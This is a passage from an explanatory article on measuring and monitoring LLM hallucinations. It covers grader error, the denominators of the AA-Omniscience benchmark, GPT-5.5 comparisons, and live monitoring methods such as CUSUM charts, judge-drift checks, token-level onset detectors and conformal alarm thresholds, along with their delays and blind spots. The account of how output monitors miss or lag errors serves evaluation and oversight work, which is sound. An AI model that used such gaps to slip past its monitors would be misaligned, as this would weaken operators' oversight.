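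Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false. People find 20 and wrongly flag none. The grader finds 45 but also flags 60 correct claims. It finds more than twice as many real errors as the people do, but its flags imply an error rate of 10.5% when the true rate is 5%. OpenAI's explanation accounts for missed errors but not for false alarms. Inspecting disagreements between the grader and the people can't reveal mistakes they share, or false claims that the grader never extracted.

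The 75% agreement rate is hard to interpret. If people and the grader disagreed on 25% of claims, and only the grader flagged an error in most of these cases, it must have flagged at least 12.5% of the claims in the check. By comparison, the later GPT-5.2 card gives an error rate of 1.1% of claims for GPT-5 on prompts that resemble ordinary conversations, according to the news site Aigazine. The check therefore probably used claims with far more errors than usual, or claims from weaker models, so agreement on ordinary claims could be much higher or lower than 75%.

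OpenAI has good evidence that GPT-5 made fewer errors than o3 on these prompts, but weaker evidence about how many it made. If the grader raised false alarms equally often for both models, the measured improvement would be smaller than the real one. The measured improvement would be too large if GPT-5's errors were harder for the grader to spot than o3's. This is possible, but the difference would have to be very large to account for a 65% reduction.

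The GPT-5.2 figures that Aigazine reports also show how much it matters whether errors are counted per claim or per response. GPT-5.2 made errors in 0.8% of claims, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The two rates would differ by roughly this much if each response made about seven claims and errors occurred independently. Readers who want to know how often ChatGPT's answers contain a serious error need the per-response rate.

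### Deliberately difficult conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for a faster version of GPT-5.5, replaces representative prompts with three harder sets. The first resembles fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, the second consists of conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI used a grader with web access to measure the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one such claim. It found significant improvements over GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets, particularly the third.

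Difficult prompts make differences between models much easier to detect. If a new model halves the error rate from 2% to 1% of responses, a typical 95% interval for the difference needs about 1,100 responses from each model to exclude zero. If it halves the rate from 40% to 20%, about 40 responses from each are enough. But error rates on difficult prompts don't describe ordinary use, as OpenAI warns. To work out a model's overall error rate from a 30% rate on such prompts, a reader would also need to know how common they are and how the model does on the rest.

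Selecting conversations by past failures can also favour the new model. Suppose two models each consistently answer 5% of questions wrongly, and the two sets of questions are unrelated. In conversations where users caught the old model's errors, the old model will be wrong every time and the new one only 5% of the time. The new model's error rate will look twenty times lower, even though the two are equally accurate overall. OpenAI's flagged conversations come from users of several earlier models, which should weaken this effect but won't remove it if the comparison model is one of those earlier models.

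Users flag only the errors they notice. They soon find out if a shop's opening time was wrong, but they may never find out that a plausible detail about medieval history was false. Some flags will also be mistaken, because the user believed a misconception and the model's answer was correct.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses conversations that users had flagged, and measures both whether the new reply contains any factual error and whether it repeats the error that the user flagged. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were clearest at settings that allow little reasoning.

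Checking for a repeated error is easier than checking a whole reply because the user's complaint identifies the mistake to look for, even though it doesn't supply the right answer. But a model can avoid the old mistake by making a new one or by leaving the subject out. A low repeat rate is therefore good evidence that a known problem has gone away but poor evidence of general accuracy, especially if the developer trained on similar complaints. The measure that counts any error includes new mistakes. OpenAI expects both rates to be much higher than in production, so neither measures how often GPT-6 Astra hallucinates for its users.

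### AA-Omniscience and its denominators

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes Artificial Analysis' benchmark of the same name, which tests factual knowledge with 6,000 questions that have gold answers. They cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard enough for leading models. One question requires the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and its gold answer is 24.8.

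The models get no documents and no web search. The prompt tells them to give only the answer, and to admit it if they don't know, because that is better than being wrong. A grading model then classes each reply as correct ($c$), partly correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$). For the coal question, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The benchmark reports three figures:

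$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

With the last denominator, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It measures how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, so a rate of 86% doesn't mean that 86% of its answers are false.

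A ranking of models by error rate can reverse depending on whether the rate is calculated over all questions or only those the model answered. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5's reasoning version answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% wrongly, and declined the remaining 5%. The smaller mini version answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The mini version therefore has the lower error rate over all questions, but the higher one over the questions it answered (about 54%, compared with 42% for the larger model).

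| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 40% | 26% |
| Questions the model attempted | 42% | 54% |
| Questions it didn't answer correctly | 89% | 33% |

The mini version gives fewer false answers to the same questions, but a definite answer deserves more trust if it comes from the larger version. The bottom row shows that the larger version hardly ever declines to answer.

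AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25 has a hallucination rate of 50%. If a new version correctly answers 20 of the questions the old one declined, it gets 70 right, gets 25 wrong and declines 5. Its hallucination rate rises to 83%, even though it makes the same number of errors and gets more questions right.

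The index avoids this problem because its denominator is fixed. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining leaves the score unchanged, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. Whether a wrong answer should count as much as a correct one depends on the user. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point, which would lower that threshold to a third. They also note that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested, since only three models scored above zero.

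Leaks are a smaller concern for *AA-Omniscience* than for most benchmarks, because Artificial Analysis published only 10% of the questions. If models had trained on those, they would do better on them than on the private ones. In October 2026, the company compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions of v1.1, the current version. The public scores were 0.2 points lower on average, and the correlation was 0.991. This is good evidence against widespread training on the public questions, although the average could hide one or two exceptions.

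### GPT-5.5 on both kinds of test

*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded on the benchmark. Its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. That rate covers only the 43% of questions GPT-5.5 failed to answer correctly, so it gave a wrong answer to 37% of all questions (86% of 43%).

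The same can be calculated for the other two models from their index scores, which Artificial Analysis put at 33 for Gemini and 26 for Claude. If $x$ is the index divided by 100 and $h$ is the hallucination rate, accuracy is $(x+h)/(1+h)$. For Gemini this gives 0.83/1.50, or 55%. The table also includes GPT-5.4, the predecessor, for which Aigazine reported an accuracy of roughly 50% and a hallucination rate close to 89%. All the figures are approximate.

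| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong | Published hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 44% | 6% | 47% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 29% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 30% | 36% |

GPT-5.5 does worse than its two rivals on every measure of error in the table, so the criticism of it was fair. But its gap with Claude is 50 percentage points in the published rate and only 9 points when errors are counted as a share of definite answers. Claude's published rate is low mostly because it declined or only partly answered about a third of the questions. The comparison with Gemini is more damaging for OpenAI, because Gemini got almost as many questions right as GPT-5.5 with far fewer errors.

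The table also resolves most of the apparent contradiction with OpenAI's own results. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, and the benchmark results for those two models are consistent with OpenAI's. Wrong answers fell from about 44% to 37% of all questions, a relative drop of 16%. The published hallucination rate fell by only three percentage points because the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly fell almost as fast as the number of wrong answers.

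OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. It reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, while its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The first figure probably means that 23% fewer of the claims were false. Taken literally, it would put the share of correct claims above 100% if more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct.

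GPT-5.5's claims are false 23% less often than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contain an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose GPT-5.4 makes ten claims per response, 5% of them are false, and the errors are independent. Then about 40% of its responses contain an error. If GPT-5.5's claims are false 23% less often, or 3.85% of the time, and it makes between twelve and thirteen claims per response, about 39% of its responses contain an error. Making a quarter more claims therefore cancels almost all of the reduction in responses with errors. Each response has about three more true claims and still has about half a false claim on average. This is better for someone who wants a thorough answer, but makes almost no difference to someone who has to check every response for mistakes.

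Answer length has no such effect on AA-Omniscience, where each reply is a single short answer. The benchmark also leaves models little room to express doubt. In a conversation, a model can warn the user by replying "24.8, but I'm not certain." AA-Omniscience calls for the answer with no explanation, so the model must either answer without a caveat or decline.

Declining to answer also affects the two tests differently. On AA-Omniscience, it is the main way to lower the hallucination rate. In OpenAI's test, a reply that declines contains no false claims, so it counts as a response without an error and adds little or nothing to the claim-level rate. The AA-Omniscience prompt also states that no answer is better than a wrong one, which ChatGPT users seldom say.

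Web access probably matters more than any of these factors. AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, but ChatGPT can search by default, and a model that is bad at detecting gaps in its knowledge does less harm if it looks things up. OpenAI doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5 could search when it answered the flagged conversations. Search wouldn't eliminate hallucinations, though, as GPT-5.2's results on HalluHard showed.

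The questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose one claim in ten in ordinary conversations is as obscure as an AA-Omniscience question, and GPT-5.5 gets 39% of those wrong and 1% of the others. Overall, 4.8% of its claims are then wrong, even though its hallucination rate on the benchmark is 86%. These proportions are invented. Neither test measures the real ones, because AA-Omniscience contains only hard questions and OpenAI's set contains only conversations that had already gone wrong.

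AA-Omniscience is the better guide for choosing a model if the work involves specialist facts and the model can't search the web. For that work, GPT-5.5 would need close supervision, and Gemini or Claude would have been safer. OpenAI's result is better evidence that upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would reduce errors in the kind of conversation that had caused trouble before. It doesn't show how GPT-5.5 compares with Claude or Gemini, because OpenAI doesn't report results for them and nobody outside the company can run the test.

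### Where the benchmark stands now

Fixed benchmarks change as well. In September 2026, near the end of version 1 of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, its page listed GPT-6 Astra first on the index with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy with 67%. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000, and most models scored lower on it. In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, but a higher score on harder questions is progress.

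Fable 5.2 fails to answer 21% of questions correctly, and its two scores imply that it gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, at 8%. Judging by its name, LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters, and its rate is presumably low because it declines nearly every question. Few people would choose it over Fable 5.2 to answer factual questions.

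Artificial Analysis also combines several benchmarks into a general Intelligence Index, and AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of it. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy now counts for 10% of the index and a low hallucination rate for the other 5%. A model that declined every question would still earn the full 5%.

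## Raising an alarm during live use

A company running a live service has to watch for a rise in errors across all its answers, perhaps after an update, and for single answers that start to go wrong while the model is still writing them. Detecting a higher error rate takes days and thousands of answers, but the company has to catch a single bad answer within a few words, with far less evidence.

### Watching the flagged share

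Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment, and the same chart works for a detector's flags. Suppose a service gives 1,000 answers a day and its detector normally flags 8% of them. The daily figure varies by chance even when nothing has changed, with a standard deviation (sigma) of about 0.86 percentage points. A control chart plots each day's share and raises an alarm above a limit three standard deviations from the normal level:

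$$0.08 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1000}} \approx 0.106$$

If nothing changes, the daily share of flagged answers exceeds 10.6% by chance about once in 740 days. If the share rises to 10% and stays there, it exceeds the limit on about 27% of days, so detection takes about four days on average. The chart counts flags rather than true errors, but if the detector has the sensitivity of 0.75 and specificity of 0.96 used earlier, this rise means nearly 30 more hallucinated answers a day, and about a hundred of these additional answers reach users before the alarm.

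A smaller rise takes much longer to detect. At 9%, the share crosses the limit on only 4% of days, so an alarm takes about 24 days on average. The chart uses only one day's figure at a time, so three weeks of slightly high figures raise no alarm unless one of them crosses the limit.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds the evidence up. If $x_t$ is the number of flags on day $t$, the running total is

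$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and the alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives a formula for the best $k$ when the data are counts. To tell 8% from 9% of 1,000 answers it gives 84.9, about halfway between the 80 flags expected on a normal day and the 90 expected after the change. With $k$ = 85, a normal day lowers the total by 5 on average, and it keeps returning to zero. After the rise, each day adds 5 on average. Here are six invented days at the higher rate, with $h$ = 36.

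| Day | Flags | Flags minus 85 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | +7 | 7 |
| 2 | 88 | +3 | 10 |
| 3 | 95 | +10 | 20 |
| 4 | 84 | −1 | 19 |
| 5 | 97 | +12 | 31 |
| 6 | 91 | +6 | 37 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm on day 6, although no single day came near the control chart's limit of 106 flags. Its total was last at zero before day 1, so the estimated start of the change is day 1.

An approximation due to David Siegmund gives the average number of days before an alarm:

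$$\frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

For this formula, $k$ is measured from the normal level and both $k$ and $h$ are in standard deviations, so here they are 0.58 and 4.2. The formula gives about 750 days between false alarms, which makes them as rare as the control chart's. Subtracting the size of the shift (1.17 standard deviations) from $k$ in the same formula gives the delay after a change, which is about 8 days compared with the control chart's 24. For the larger rise to 10%, the delay falls only from nearly four days to about three. Bourazas recommends neither chart alone, and in practice people often run both because the control chart reacts at once to a large, sudden jump.

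These calculations assume that each day's count is independent of the last, which is doubtful for a live service. For example, a news story can lead thousands of people to ask the same difficult question for a week. In one of Bourazas's examples, a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations gives one every 38 when the correlation between consecutive observations is 0.5. The usual remedy is to model the normal pattern, including weekends, and chart departures from it.

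A chart also needs a stable period to define "normal", and some declines begin too early to leave one. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied a CUSUM chart within long conversations and caught only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with another. Quality had been declining since the first turn, so the baseline was measured during the decline.

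### Working out what changed

Xie argues that this kind of monitoring should be a standard part of running a language model, and lists what can drift: the questions, the users, the documents available for retrieval, the tools, the rules about refusing, and the model itself. The paper proposes a framework without experiments, but the list is a useful warning. An alarm on the flagged share shows only that something on the list, or the detector itself, has changed.

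A change in the questions users ask can produce the whole rise from 8% to 10%. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, with 6% of answers flagged, and 10% are hard, with 26% flagged. The overall share of flagged answers is 8%. If hard questions grow to 20% of the total, that share rises to 10%, even though the model is as good as before on both kinds. Whether this is a false alarm depends on the purpose of the chart. Users are getting more bad answers, but rolling back the latest update won't help them.

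Hospitals face the same problem when they monitor surgeons, since a run of deaths may only mean that the patients were sicker. They use risk-adjusted charts, which compare each patient's outcome with that patient's risk. A monitoring team could similarly compare each day's flags with the number expected from that day's mix of questions. However, *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) examined over 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery and found that even adjusted charts gave more false alarms when patients were at lower risk on average. The alarm threshold therefore needs to be rechecked whenever the mix of questions changes a lot.

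An updated judge model can have the same effect. If an update lowers the judge's specificity from 96% to 94%, the flagged share rises from 8% to 9.9% with no change in the answers. If the judge belongs to another company, that company may update it without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) monitored 53 model services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. It used prompts for which the model's top choices of next token are almost equally likely, so that even a small change in the model can alter the output. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per service, but they don't show whether the judge's verdicts have changed.

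A fixed set of human-labelled answers can reveal a change in the judge. The judge scores the same answers at regular intervals, and since neither the answers nor the labels change, any lasting shift in its scores must come from the judge. In the example, the less specific judge would wrongly flag about four more of 200 sound answers. If the judge normally repeats its verdicts, even four changed verdicts on identical answers are hard to explain unless the judge has changed.

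In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this with streams of 1,200 assistant answers or summaries and a change after the 300th. The judge rated qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and after every fifth live answer it also rescored one of 200 human-labelled answers. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, scores rose by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. The monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 live answers. With only 50 labelled answers, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs.

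A more lenient judge can't make a product look worse, so the harder test gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores. Li's rule attributes the main alarm to the judge if the alarm on the labelled answers comes before it or within 300 live answers after it. The rule correctly identified a changed judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and all 120 on summaries. In half of those runs the system had also become worse, but the rule reports only the change in the judge, so a team that finds one has to recheck the system after recalibrating the judge.

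The team can't use Li's labelled answers to tell whether the model has got worse or the questions have got harder, because neither change affects those answers. To tell the two apart, the team can also ask the current system a fixed set of old questions and grade its new answers.

| What changed | Flags on live answers | Flags on fixed, human-labelled answers | Flags on new answers to fixed questions |
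|---|---|---|---|
| The model or its retrieval got worse | Rise | Stay the same | Rise |
| The questions got harder | Rise | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| The judge got stricter | Rise | Rise | Rise |

Both fixed sets go out of date, as gold answers do. If a labelled answer becomes false and the judge starts to flag it, the judge will seem to have drifted even though it is right.

### Catching an answer as it goes wrong

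*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies the CUSUM to single answers, with tokens in place of days. It uses 2,700 answers from the test portion of RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied text in which people marked the hallucinated passages. Of these answers, 943 contain at least one hallucination. The paper measures how many more tokens the model writes between the onset, defined as the first hallucinated token, and the alarm.

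The detector describes each token with 33 numbers, drawn from word statistics, entailment scores and token probabilities. If $X_t$ is the description of token $t$, the running total is

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(X_t)}{p_0(X_t)}\right)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of that description among hallucinated and sound tokens. A description three times as common among hallucinated tokens adds ln 3, or 1.1, and one three times as common among sound tokens subtracts 1.1. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold.

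Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, so a delay means little without the false-alarm interval, the average number of sound tokens between false alarms. Itkin mostly compares detectors at an interval of 100 tokens. Classical theory then gives a minimum delay. Each hallucinated token supplies on average about 3.5 nats of evidence (the average of the logarithm in the formula), and an interval of 100 requires about ln 100 = 4.6 nats before an alarm:

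$$\frac{\ln 100}{3.5} \approx 1.3 \text{ tokens}$$

The lower bound of 1.3 tokens applies only to detectors that use these 33 measurements. Even for them it is optimistic, because it assumes neighbouring tokens are independent.

In practice nobody has the exact probabilities $p_1$ and $p_0$. When Itkin approximated them with simple bell curves, the average delay was about 41 tokens. The table shows detectors that learned their scores from labelled examples, all at a false-alarm interval of 100. The recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens, while the two detectors above it score each token separately.

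| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent network's average delay of 11 to 13 tokens is nine or ten times the floor, and it covers only the onsets the network caught, which were under a third of the total. Itkin's abstract applies "under a third" to every detector, but the boosted trees caught 40%, though more slowly. If a miss counts as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens.

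Even an alarm 11 tokens after a hallucination begins is late, because hallucinated passages in RAGTruth average about 11 tokens and the false statement is typically ending by then. A service could compensate by briefly holding text back. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, displaying everything 20 tokens late adds a delay of 0.4 seconds and would keep many of the caught errors off the screen. This doesn't help with the onsets that the detector misses, which seem to me the more serious problem.

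The false-alarm interval is also much too short for most uses. An answer in this collection has about 120 tokens, so an interval of 100 tokens means more than one false alarm per sound answer on average. If false alarms occur at random, about 70% of sound answers would trigger at least one. To keep that share to 1%, the interval would have to be about 12,000 tokens. Frequent false alarms probably explain some of the misses too, because Itkin doesn't credit a detector that fires before the onset. The recurrent CUSUM caught 19% of onsets at an interval of 50 tokens and 32% at 200, although a stricter threshold would normally catch fewer.

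The recurrent CUSUM improved on logistic regression by 19 tokens. Itkin attributes about 13 of those to a better score for each token and only 4.5 to adding up evidence over time. The remaining two are within the noise. The learned score also extracts only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats available per token, which by itself would put the delay at about 6 tokens. In Itkin's tests, neither adding a measure of consistency across five fresh samples nor changing how the network was trained reduced the delay. Better measurements of each token might, and a model's hidden states are an obvious source.

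*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) does use internal signals, and reports raising an alarm within about 1.2 tokens of the start of a hallucination. It looks for wrong names and similar details, such as "Zurich" as the capital of France, where the error lasts only a word or two. It finds 68.4% of the hallucinated tokens in such details, and 71.8% of the tokens it flags are hallucinated, so more than a quarter of flagged tokens would cause a false interruption. These results are encouraging for names and dates, but they aren't directly comparable with Itkin's results on longer passages.

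### Why AUROC hides the delay

AUROC compares the scores of hallucinated and non-hallucinated tokens without regard to their order. Suppose a false passage has twelve tokens. One detector gives high scores to the first six, and another gives equally high scores to the last six. Their AUROCs are identical, but the first detector raises the alarm immediately and the second only after half the passage has been output. Itkin's recurrent network misses most hallucination onsets despite a token-level AUROC of about 0.79.

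Some published AUROCs also depend on seeing the whole answer. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, reached 0.840 on RAGTruth with a network that reads the answer in both directions, so it can use later words to judge earlier ones. This works for marking a finished answer, but a live monitor can't do it because the later words haven't been generated yet.

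The most extreme example comes from a different failure, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, compared monitors on the model Apertus 8B after setting the thresholds to allow false alarms on about 5% of healthy answers. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.9994 for whole answers, and its first alarm came a median of 172 tokens before the repetition began. A trivial rule that flags an answer only when it hits the length limit had an AUROC of 0.9990, but its alarm came 3,276 tokens after the repetition began. The trivial rule scores so well because an answer stuck in a loop always runs to the limit. Hallucinations have no such reliable sign, but the evaluation problem is the same. De Negri and colleagues' remedy is to fix the rate of false alarms first and then measure when the alarms occur, which works for any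 failure with a marked starting point.

### Guarantees that hold however often one checks

A monitor that checks an answer after every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, so a false-alarm interval of 100 tokens leads to false alarms on most sound answers. Monitoring an error rate has the same problem. When Li ran a common statistical test at the 5% level after each new score on the human-labelled answers, it raised false alarms on 75% of the assistant-answer streams and 67% of the summary streams in which nothing had changed.

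Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, solve this by counting false alarms per answer instead of per check. Their monitor gives the unfinished answer a safety score at each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. A sound answer therefore causes a false alarm exactly when its lowest score is below the threshold, however many checks there were. To set the threshold, they use finished answers with known labels. With $n$ sound answers and a false-alarm budget of $\epsilon$, they choose the highest threshold that satisfies

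$$\frac{\text{sound answers that ever fall below it} + 1}{n + 1} \le \epsilon$$

With 199 sound answers for calibration and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is set so that at most nine of those answers ever fall below it. This guarantees that, averaged over possible calibration samples, no more than 5% of new sound answers will raise an alarm at any point. A stricter version holds for nearly every calibration sample rather than on average, but it catches fewer errors.

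The main alternative is an e-process, which works like a bet against the answer being sound. The monitor starts with £1 and multiplies its stake at each step according to how much better the scores so far fit a bad answer than a sound one. If the answer is sound, the bet is fair, and the chance of the stake ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. Raising an alarm at £20 therefore keeps false alarms to at most 5%, however often the stake is checked. Li's monitor applies the same principle across answers to limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, whereas control charts and CUSUMs only limit how often false alarms occur.

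Schirmer and colleagues compared their threshold with two versions of *E-valuator* (2025), a monitor based on e-processes, on mathematical solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B. A separate model scored each step. The threshold raised its alarms about halfway through a wrong solution, while E-valuator caught more wrong solutions but much later. One version of E-valuator also exceeded its budget on Mistral's solutions at the 5% and 10% levels. The fair-bet guarantee is exact only with the true odds, which the monitor has to estimate in practice. The delays are measured as shares of the whole solution, not from the first mistake, so an alarm at the halfway point might come before the error or long after it.

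A guarantee of this kind does not make the monitor good at finding errors. With a false-alarm limit of 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50% when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate model's scores with Mistral's own token probabilities. The guarantee also depends on calibration answers that resemble the live ones, as do the corrections to an error rate. Individual alarms don't show when the live answers have changed, which is a strong reason to keep the daily chart running too. After the chart detects a change, Xie recommends suspending the guarantee and rebuilding it with new data.

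### Choosing a response

An alarm is useful only if someone has decided how to respond to it. The detector in the daily example flags 80 of 1,000 answers, of which about 42 contain a hallucination and 38 are sound. It misses another 14 answers that contain a hallucination. The main options for responding differ in how much harm or extra work the 38 false alarms cause.

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | What happens to a real error |
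|---|---|---|
| Log it | Almost nothing | The user still sees it |
| Warn the user | A good answer looks doubtful, and people learn to ignore warnings | The user may check it |
| Search for evidence | A few seconds and the price of a search | The system can correct it if it finds a reliable page |
| Withhold the answer | The user loses a good answer | It never reaches the user |
| Send it to a person | A few minutes of someone's time | The reviewer may catch it |

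Reviewing all 80 flags at two minutes each would take 2.7 hours a day and, at $16 an hour, cost about $43. That is little for a medical service but too much for a free quiz app. A specialist reviewer would cost far more.

For withholding, simple arithmetic gives the break-even point. If $q$ is the probability that an answer is wrong, withholding it is worthwhile when

$$q > \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

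If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, withholding an answer is worthwhile only when $q$ exceeds 50%. Flagged answers are wrong 53% of the time, so withholding them is only slightly better than showing them, and a search is the better choice. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even point is under 5% and withholding is clearly right. In that case, it also makes sense to set the threshold by a limit on misses instead of false alarms, which Schirmer and colleagues' method allows.

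If an alarm interrupts an answer halfway, the model has to start again or revise, and the user may already have read the false part. Reasoning models can avoid this because they draft before they reply. *SecReason* (2026) scans the code in a model's draft for security flaws and inserts a warning into the draft, so that the model can repair the code before anyone receives it. The same method could work for a doubtful date or citation, but the user would wait longer for the answer.

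An alarm about the overall rate requires slower steps. The team can rescore the labelled answers, rerun the fixed questions and have people label a random sample of recent answers. If the model really has got worse, Xie's options include falling back to another system or suspending the affected feature.

In some uses, acting on flagged answers is not enough, whatever the action. About 1.5% of the answers that this detector passes are wrong. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even error rate is 1%, so even unflagged answers are too risky to send out unchecked.
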